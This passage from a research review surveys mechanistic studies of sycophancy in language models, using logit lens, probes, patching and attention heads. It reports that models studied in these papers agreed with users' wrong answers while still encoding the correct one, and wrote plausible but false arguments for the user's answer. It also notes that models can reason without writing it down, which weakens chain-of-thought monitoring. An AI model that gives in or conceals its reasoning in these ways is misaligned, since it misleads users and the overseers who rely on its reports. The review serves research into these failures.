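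Adding a bridge also doesn't show that the agent was using the one it had. A more direct test would be to remove the bridge's direction from agents that resisted the group and check whether they then gave in.

### When one user pushes

Most studies of the activations behind giving in involve a single user and read the answer itself, and they seem to contradict *Silent Dissent*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put "I believe the right answer is B", always a wrong option, before general-knowledge questions. Seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters agreed with it 63.7 per cent of the time on average. To see where the preference arose, the researchers took the logit lens's scores for the four options at every layer and rescaled them:

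score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

The model's most favoured option always scores 1 and its least favoured 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, no option led in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead unless the user had given an opinion, in which case the user's answer did. With an opinion in the prompt, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so at this position the opinion had no such preference to override.

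Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, go further and report that the correct answer is erased. They added a wrong hint after medical exam questions and attributed it to people from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The physician's hint did the most damage, cutting accuracy to 15 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. (Wang and colleagues had found that a user's claimed expertise hardly mattered. The two studies differ in whether the opinion comes before or after the question and in who holds it, either of which could explain this.)

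Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the correct letter from activations on prompts with no hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma 2 9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell after a late layer from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

A score so far below guessing means the probes were confidently predicting the hinted letter. Like the probe that reversed on opposite day, they may track the answer the model is about to give, in which case the low score is not evidence of erasure. Joswin and colleagues argue that a change of encoding alone can't explain the result because a non-linear probe also failed, but both kinds of probe were trained on the same hint-free examples. Ni and Zou's failed control gives another reason to doubt that a readout at the answer position can detect a hidden preference. A fair test of erasure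 would be to fit a new probe on prompts with hints, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* did for a similar problem.

The logit lens only picks up information that is already in the form of an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for earlier traces by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. They copied last-token activations from a run without a user opinion into a run with one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this began to restore the correct answer from around layer 12, although the logit lens showed nothing until layer 17. The user's opinion had therefore reached the last token before the model retrieved any answer. The apparent late override starts earlier, when the opinion biases which answer the model looks up.

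Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a similar delay. They instructed Gemma 2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A linear probe could distinguish the three kinds of agreement from layer 14, but the logit lens showed nearly identical outputs until about layer 23.

Chen and colleagues traced the effect of the user's opinion to a small set of attention heads. Switching those heads off removed most of Llama's agreement with the user and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. The same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so they were not just copying a word.

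When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", mostly different heads were responsible. Several of them strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer while the model was changing its answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads encode the original answer in order to suppress it. They haven't shown the suppression, but the probes show that the abandoned answer was still encoded in components that a readout of the final answer would miss.

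### Heads that mark a claim as wrong

A model that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses this example and argues for the second explanation. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were on both lists, far more than would be expected by chance.

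Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements stayed at about 70 per cent. The heads therefore help the model resist a user's wrong opinions but aren't its only means of telling true from false. Training may also leave these heads in place. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3, its agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent, but the overlap between the two lists hardly changed.

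The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The ranking compares wrong opinions with right ones whether or not the model agreed with them, and Gemma 2 2B resisted 72 per cent of the wrong ones. The signal could be strong when the model resists and weak when it gives in. Silencing the heads shows that the signal prevents agreement, which fits this reading at least as well as the title's. To show that a model registers the error even when it gives in, a researcher would have to measure the signal only in the replies where it agreed with a wrong opinion.

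Pandey's tests also covered only a single turn. At 70 billion parameters, the shared heads were no longer necessary for the behaviour, probably because other components could also produce it.

Ni and Zou cite a single-user study in which Davide and Collova used the J-lens and found that a model that went along with a question's false assumption still represented the true entity. The single-user studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The correct answer tends to disappear where the model prepares its reply, but studies that look at particular attention heads, or at an unstated premise, still find traces of what the model would need to reach that answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models that answered immediately.

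### Giving in during reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can give in gradually, over many sentences. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences responsible. Four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters talked with a user who eventually asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Each model had answered the question correctly more than half the time without pressure.

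For every sentence in the reasoning, Duszenko had the model complete the text 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 points. In one case, the user said a tsunami had destroyed his grandmother's village, then suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model reasoned correctly for four sentences and brought up the village in the fifth. Duszenko also appended "the answer is:" after each sentence and scored the options, in effect creating a fork inside the reasoning. At the fifth sentence, the log-odds of the correct answer over the user's fell from 5.4 to −2.4, which means its probability relative to the user's answer fell from over 99 to about 8 per cent.

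Linear probes on the activations at the end of a sentence could distinguish these anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer. Their accuracy was 74 to 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Another readout used the same activations to predict the log-odds, and in the best model it accounted for 74 per cent of their variation. Since the log-odds come from forcing the model to answer, this readout estimates the answer the model would give if someone stopped it there, but without adding any text.

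Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not settle it in advance. The claim that single sentences commit the model is harder to accept. There were 1,462 sycophantic anchors, and by the paper's percentages only about 140 of the 509 pieces of reasoning contained any strong anchor, so those had at least ten each on average. If every anchor cut the chance of a correct answer by half or more, the model must have recovered repeatedly in between, which looks more like wavering than commitment.

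The reasoning text is also a readout, and sometimes the easiest one to use. In an example from Joswin and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B had to predict a diabetic patient's urine values. It correctly reasoned that bicarbonate would be low both with and without the physician's wrong hint, but with the hint it chose an option in which bicarbonate was high. The text showed that the model could still work out the right answer, which is hard to reconcile with erasure.

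In other cases, the change was hard to see in the text. About 41 per cent of Duszenko's sycophantic anchors were plausible but false arguments for the user's answer, which a reader who didn't know the subject could mistake for the model's honest view. Visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker substitute for reading activations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write.
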